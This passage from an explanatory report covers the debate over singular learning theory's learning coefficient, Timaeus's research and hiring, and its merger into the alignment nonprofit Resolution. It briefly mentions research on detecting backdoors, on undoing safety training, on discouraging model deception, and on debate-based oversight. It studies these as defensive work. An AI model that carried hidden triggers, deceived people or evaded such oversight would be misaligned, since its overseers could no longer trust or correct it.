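Vaintrob praised Timaeus's work on attention heads, susceptibilities and influence functions, but said that none of these were "properly SLT results", since they rely only on general links between Bayesian learning, information theory and thermodynamics. The Bayesian influence function supports his view, because its derivation needs a posterior and a covariance but no singularity. Lau and colleagues did use SLT when they checked their estimator on deep linear networks. Aoyagi's theorem gives the true λ for these networks, and the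 estimates matched it in networks with up to a hundred million parameters.

### An example with 256 parameters

No reply appears directly under the 2025 note, but a follow-up post drew a technical argument. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob chose a model that really is singular and asked how much data it takes to reach Watanabe's limit. The network has 128 hidden neurons and computes

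f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x),

and the true function is zero. If every b is zero, the output is zero whatever the a's are. That fixes 128 of the 256 parameters, so λ is at most 64, and Vaintrob took 64 to be its value.

He then split the output into a series of standard curves, the Hermite polynomials, so that the loss is the sum of their squared coefficients. These shrink very fast. If the b's are no larger than 1, the k-th squared coefficient is very roughly exp(−π√k), and only odd k occur because tanh is an odd function. A curve whose squared coefficient is well below 1/n has no noticeable effect on the posterior, and each of the others adds at most about 1/2 to the estimate. For the estimate to reach 64, 128 curves would need to have a noticeable effect, which takes about 10²² data points. With a million data points, only about ten would, and the estimate would be no more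 than about 5. In Vaintrob's own sampling experiment, the estimate rose with the square of log n, as he expected, though he warned that such sampling is notoriously finicky.

Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student working on SLT in Melbourne, replied that there was a problem with the example and pointed to the upper bound. A direct calculation supports him, because the a's can be chosen so that the neurons cancel one another. Keep every b below a small number t, and choose the a's so that the terms proportional to x add up to almost nothing. The output is then of order t³ instead of t. To keep the loss below ε, t only has to be about ε^(1/6), so the b's fill a volume of about ε^(128/6). The condition on the a's contributes another factor of ε^(1/3). This shows that λ is at most 21.7. Cancelling the first i odd powers of x in the same way gives

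λ ≤ (128 + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

which is smallest at i = 11, where it is about 5.65.

The true coefficient is therefore less than a tenth of Vaintrob's figure. By the same rough count of curves, the minimum amount of data falls from 10²² points to a few million. The limit may well require more data than that, but this network is no longer evidence that it is out of reach.

Vaintrob's argument works better for wider networks. With 10,000 hidden neurons, the corresponding bound is 50. If the true λ is close to that, the minimum is again enormous, around 10¹⁹ data points. Gerraty seemed willing to accept an argument repaired in this way but questioned how general it was. In a two-layer linear network learning the zero function, λ is 1/2 however many hidden neurons there are, so the argument fails there. In the comments on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob agreed that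 linear networks have a much lower λ, and said the same of some unusual activation functions.

### What experiments could decide

Vaintrob thinks the estimate does reflect a singularity in two exceptional cases: very symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic networks, and models with about twenty parameters. SLT has passed its most precise tests in almost exactly these cases, on deep linear networks and on the 18-parameter model with pentagons and hexagons. The language models that alignment researchers care about fall under neither exception.

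*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), whose author admits to only a cursory knowledge of the literature, reaches a similar view with a different argument. It argues that large networks never get close to a minimum in training, because SGD uses small random batches, and the resulting noise hides small differences in loss. Parameters whose losses differ by less than the noise would then be effectively equivalent, even if the loss has no exact singularity. On this view, most of the intuition behind SLT survives, but the level of noise would matter as much as the geometry.

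Part of the dispute is about words. Vaintrob would like researchers to use terms from physics for what they measure, and to stop calling the estimate a "learning coefficient" when nobody has connected it to a singularity. The older usage persists in *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026), which introduces SLT as describing a network's complexity "through the geometry of its loss singularities".

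The rest can be tested with existing tools. If a singularity determines the estimate, the estimate should level off as researchers lower the sampler's temperature, which has the same effect as raising n. If Vaintrob is right, it should keep changing over the whole range they can reach. He says it does not level off in the networks of interest, but his note gives no measurements. Even if he is right, a rise in the LLC during training can still reveal that a network's structure is changing. But comparisons between networks would hold only at one temperature, and researchers could no longer multiply a single λ by log n when working out which of two solutions has the higher posterior probability.

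## Where did academic work and alignment priorities conflict?

The forum dispute was about how much the mathematics proves, but the people working on SLT also had to decide how much time to spend on it, what to publish, and whether a university was the right place for the work. Murfet described several of these conflicts himself. The evidence for others is indirect, such as the skills Timaeus advertised for.

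### Slow mathematics and short timelines

In his 2024 interview with AXRP, Murfet said that the more he believed AI systems capable of proving theorems were coming, the harder he found it to continue his old work. He valued proving a theorem because it would then appear sooner than it would have without him, and that gain shrinks if machines will soon prove theorems easily. If a theorem would otherwise take forty years to appear, proving it now gains forty years, but only ten if an AI system could prove it ten years from now. Murfet said it didn't really matter whether such systems were ten or thirty years away, because mathematics is such a long-term endeavour.

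Mathematics that might help with alignment is useful only if it is ready before the systems it is supposed to make safe. Someone who expects capable AI soon therefore has a reason to leave pure mathematics, but also to doubt that a slow theory like SLT will be ready in time. Murfet gave the first reason on AXRP. The second is an inference from it, though he later helped found an organisation on the premise that superintelligence may be only a few years away.

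Murfet also defended research that might only become useful much later. In a forum comment on agent foundations, he described the alignment problem as coming in waves, where solving one only gives people the chance to face the next. The first wave is getting today's language models not to say offensive things. He expected intuition to help little in the later waves, as happened in physics once physicists studied very small scales, and he thought abstract theory would be one of the few guides left. He wrote that it would be foolish to bet everything on the first three waves and have nothing ready for the fourth. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much effort to reserve for the fourth wave, which depends on how quickly the waves follow one another.

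Another possibility was that SLT would turn out to be a distraction. Programmers and mathematicians use "nerd-snipe" for a problem so appealing to a certain kind of mind that it draws people away from more important work. Murfet told AXRP that Watanabe's book had "seemed designed to nerd-snipe me", and that in mid-2023 it was still appropriate to think SLT had some way to go before anyone could be sure it was not a nerd-snipe. He said this in May 2024, when he considered the approach much less speculative, so it is weak evidence of how worried he was in 2023. Vaintrob's later criticism revives part of the worry, because if the successful experiments do not depend on singularities, alignment researchers could have had the same tools without learning the algebraic geometry.

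Timaeus tried to do both kinds of work. In a hiring notice from early 2025, it listed the theoretical foundations of SLT among its research areas, alongside immediate uses of the LLC. These included measuring how easily someone could undo a model's safety training and detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

### Could the theory speed up AI itself?

Academics expect to publish, and anyone can use a published theory of deep learning, including companies that want more capable systems. Many people in the alignment community therefore judge a project by how much it helps alignment compared with how much it helps make AI systems more capable.

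In October 2023, the founders of Timaeus wrote that progress in SLT or developmental interpretability could speed up capabilities in the medium term, and that bringing more scientists into alignment could do the same. They defended the outreach by arguing that scientists would become interested anyway. They gave no such argument for the research, but they were asking other alignment researchers and organisations for advice, and they promised to set up institutional arrangements for handling the risk by the end of their current research sprint.

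While he was still at Melbourne, Murfet defended recruiting academics in a forum comment that also acknowledged the drawbacks. He wrote that the people who can do technical alignment research are largely the same people who can do capabilities research, and that they will publish one way or another. Some colleagues in his department were already publishing "stacks of papers" at machine-learning conferences. If he persuaded them to work on alignment, he wrote, they would choose whatever was interesting or likely to bring status, and would gravitate towards research that also helps capabilities. He still thought this was better than the status quo and favoured recruiting academics aggressively. He added that if recruitment really succeeded, LessWrong's norms would have less influence on decisions such as what to publish.

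Someone who belonged to both communities has documented the conflict between academic incentives and alignment norms. His defence works better for some recruits than for others. A machine-learning researcher who switches from capabilities to a topic with mixed uses probably does less harm than before. But SLT mostly attracted mathematicians and physicists, such as Elliott, who came from quantum field theory. If they would otherwise have stayed in a subject with no bearing on AI, recruiting them adds people to AI research, so the defence is weaker in their case.

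In 2024, Filan asked Murfet about the objection that SLT could advance AI capabilities. Murfet called it a very difficult question, partly because a theoretical advance can suddenly explain a great deal, whereas experiments yield insight roughly in proportion to the effort put in. He warned that his answer could therefore look foolish within six months. He thought the risk depended mostly on whether progress in capabilities would stall without a new theoretical insight. If it would, a better understanding of how data shape a network might provide that insight, and engineers could use it to design better architectures. If scaling alone was enough, capabilities would arrive anyway and SLT would add little to the danger.

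Filan pointed out that the same question arises for alignment, which gives four cases:

| | Capabilities can advance without new theory | Capabilities are stuck without new theory |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs new theory | Pursue theory | Compare how fast theory would advance each |
| Alignment does not need new theory | Compare how fast theory would advance each | Avoid theory |

Murfet thought the evidence favoured the top left, because capabilities had so far needed essentially no theory and alignment had not benefited greatly from experiments. He would reconsider if the big laboratories' empirical methods began to solve the core problems of alignment while capabilities seemed blocked. He thought people should try the research unless there was a strong argument that it was dangerous. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small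 number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years.

Timaeus is known to have taken only some of the precautions. Murfet said he had discussed the risk at length with his colleagues there, and with Lucius Bushnaq and some junior researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so Timaeus did seek advice. It also prioritized research directions that it thought balanced benefit and risk well. But seven months after the announcement, Murfet told AXRP that he had no "very systematic way" of dealing with the question. It is unconfirmed whether Timaeus later adopted a formal procedure. Its successor, Resolution, promised in 2026 to publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a review for dual use (harmful as well as beneficial uses). Its founders did not explain who would carry out the review or what would fail it.

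Timaeus's own research has made such a review more necessary. In a hiring notice for that spring, Timaeus (2026) described a method called patterning, which reweights parts of the training data to steer which structures a network develops. An alignment researcher might use patterning to discourage deception, but a company could presumably use it to strengthen a network's reasoning. This risk is an inference from how patterning works and from the route to faster capabilities that Murfet outlined in 2024, not evidence that SLT has sped up capabilities.

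### Why did Murfet leave tenure?

Murfet had directed research at Timaeus for more than a year before he left the university in early 2025. In his MATS profile, he wrote only that he left to direct Timaeus's research on AI safety. The founders of Resolution later wrote that he had left a tenured post to pioneer SLT for alignment. Neither account explains why he could not keep both jobs.

His argument about timelines was probably one motive, since tenure is most valuable to someone who wants decades to work on a problem. Money may also have mattered, because Open Philanthropy made its two grants to Timaeus in January 2025, though both motives are inferences.

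In an early forum exchange about Timaeus, Murfet wrote that he had plenty of experience supervising students and running a research group, but that building a scientific institution was a "next-level problem". He was taking advice at Melbourne, but Timaeus was not purely academic, and the university's experience did not cover all the hard parts. He also asked for introductions to people who had run scattered research groups or had balanced fundamental research with product development.

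The research itself creates the need for computing power. Murfet expected the largest transitions in a network's training to be the easiest to find, and thought that smaller ones would take more computation, better ideas or both. He said the programme could fail if a few large transitions were easy to see but everything that matters for alignment was among the very small ones, with a wide gap in between.

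Larger models also make experiments more expensive. The language model in the study of in-context learning had about 3 million parameters, and in 2025 Timaeus wanted an engineer who could scale experiments to models with about 100 billion. The computation needed for a sampling step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so with the same batch of data, each step on a model that size would take about 30,000 times as much computation. Few mathematics departments have the budget or engineers for experiments of that size.

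Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the same pressure across the field, as safety research moves to AI companies and to nonprofits that have more resources than universities and can act faster. Timaeus advertised "startup-like flexibility and speed" in the year Murfet joined it full-time. These advantages could explain his decision, but he doesn't give them as his reasons in either account of the move. He also kept his academic ties, and helped organise the focus period in Sydney that same year.

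### Whom did Timaeus want to hire?

One hiring notice appeared just as Murfet was leaving the university and the other shortly before the merger, and both show what Timaeus thought it lacked.

| | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | One research lead, two research scientists, one engineer | Three research scientists, one engineer, possibly a research lead |
| In-depth knowledge of SLT | Not required | Not required |
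| Qualification for research scientists | Bachelor's degree | Graduate degree or equivalent experience |
| Annual pay | $70,000–140,000 | $80,000–200,000 |
| Location | Remote, with an office planned in Berkeley or London | Remote, with hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London |

Timaeus was based on SLT but did not ask its researchers to know the theory well. This may have been because so few people do that the requirement would have left it with hardly any applicants, or because much of the work no longer needed that knowledge. The 2026 notice supports both explanations. It described three kinds of research scientist: an experimentalist who could work with models of more than 10 billion parameters, a statistician specialising in samplers such as SGLD, and a theorist. Only the theorist would mainly prove theorems. Even for that role, Timaeus asked for mathematical maturity, preferably with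 a doctorate, and apparently expected to teach the rest. Its existing staff had backgrounds ranging from algebraic geometry to optimisation theory.

Timaeus still valued academic training. It raised the qualification for research scientists in 2026, and its use of AI gave it a new reason to value university experience. AI assistants were already doing calculations, running experiments and writing code for its team of about 20. According to the hiring notice, the main bottleneck had shifted from doing the work to checking it. Researchers had to judge quickly whether work they had not done themselves was correct, and know which parts needed careful review. Timaeus compared this to supervising graduate students and said that candidates who had done so would stand out.

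The notice also announced a fellowship that would let tenured faculty and other senior researchers contribute to Timaeus while keeping their existing positions. In 2023 the founders had hoped to attract established scientists, but Murfet's example suggested that committing fully might mean resigning. It is unconfirmed how many professors accepted the fellowship, and Timaeus joined a larger organisation within a few months.

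### From Timaeus to Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a nonprofit called Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. Its seven founding members were Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had first brought Murfet to alignment, was not on the founding team. AISI itself remained part of the British government.

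The launch had a personal cause as well as scientific ones. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and would start an alignment nonprofit there. He had worked at AI companies and once believed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted best inside them, but he now called this a "bad take". Some safety research does need a company's access to the newest models, but he thought people in companies too easily assume that all of it does. He also thought the companies' safety work covers a fairly narrow range of strategies.

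The merger alone is weak evidence of whether Timaeus's academic approach had succeeded, because Irving's move helped set the timing. The founders' reasons for wanting a large organisation are more informative. They wrote that no existing alignment theory nonprofit had yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. They wanted researchers from different areas to work together daily, and planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If superintelligence is three years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months get only six rounds, while a group that meets weekly gets about 150. Peer review is slow by this standard, though anyone can read a preprint in the meantime.

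The founders' other reasons for wanting a large organisation were more practical. Companies might share their strongest models only with organisations that have good security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. The founders also expected one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones. They wanted $100–150 million at first and at least ten times as much later, mainly because they planned to have AI systems do much of the research, which takes a lot of computation.

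They thought this had become feasible because coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025 and AI systems had begun to produce new mathematics. Their main example was the recent disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In 2024 Murfet had described machines producing mathematics easily as a reason to doubt the value of his own work, but two years later it was part of his organisation's plan.

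Theory's role in this plan is to help people reject bad results. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 findings, of which 100 are sound and 900 flawed. If experiments catch nine in ten flawed findings, 90 remain alongside the 100 sound ones. If a mathematical check then catches nine in ten of those, only nine remain, and the flawed share falls from 47% to 8%. This works only if the two checks fail independently. A badly chosen definition can make both the proof and the experiment misleading, and the founders admit that current models lack the best human researchers' judgement in choosing definitions. They also say that some mistakes will be very hard to catch, and they are not confident that automated research will succeed in time.

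SLT has a smaller place in Resolution than it had in Timaeus. The founders listed five research areas and put SLT under one of them, learning theory, with computational mechanics and other theories of deep learning. The research directors will have considerable freedom, but all report to Irving. The founders wrote that SLT might supply the "knobs", by showing when to intervene in training, but not the settings, because it cannot determine how a model ought to behave. Levine had made the same point about the free energy formula.

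The settings would come from scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In one method, debate, two systems argue before a weaker judge. A theorist may prove that honest argument is the best strategy once both systems reach a stable pattern of play, but the proof is of little use if training never produces that pattern. Learning theory could help predict whether training will produce it.

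The founders also want to prove asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that a training method becomes safe enough once quantities such as the amount of data are large enough. They would prove these under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks as they are, and then try to bring practice as close to the assumptions as possible. The difficulty Skalse raised about SLT applies here too, since a theorem about a limit may not show how much data is enough.

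Early commenters on the launch post mostly offered encouragement and suggestions. One recommended adding research on what a powerful AI system should be aligned to, because the answer affects everything else. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 461*, welcomed the new organisation's independence, which would let it raise the alarm if a leading laboratory did something dangerous.

A couple of months after Resolution launched, *Open Thread 445* on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten reported that it had raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving, merged with Timaeus, secured an office and was approaching 30 staff. Most of these details come from Resolution's advertisement for a chief operating officer. The sum is about a hundred times the two grants of January 2025, which came from the same funder under its earlier name. At the top of Timaeus's 2026 pay range, $160 million would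 cover the salaries of 80 people for ten years, so Resolution presumably means to spend much of it on computation and security.

Resolution's founders raised the most serious objections themselves. Alignment has too few experienced researchers to lead new teams, and Resolution will compete with other organisations to hire them. It also doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, which the founders acknowledged might reduce opportunities for beginners. They hoped other organisations would train beginners, and said they might later pass on some of their own funding. The policy excludes people at the stage where many SLT researchers started, including Carroll, Farrugia-Roberts and Hoogland.
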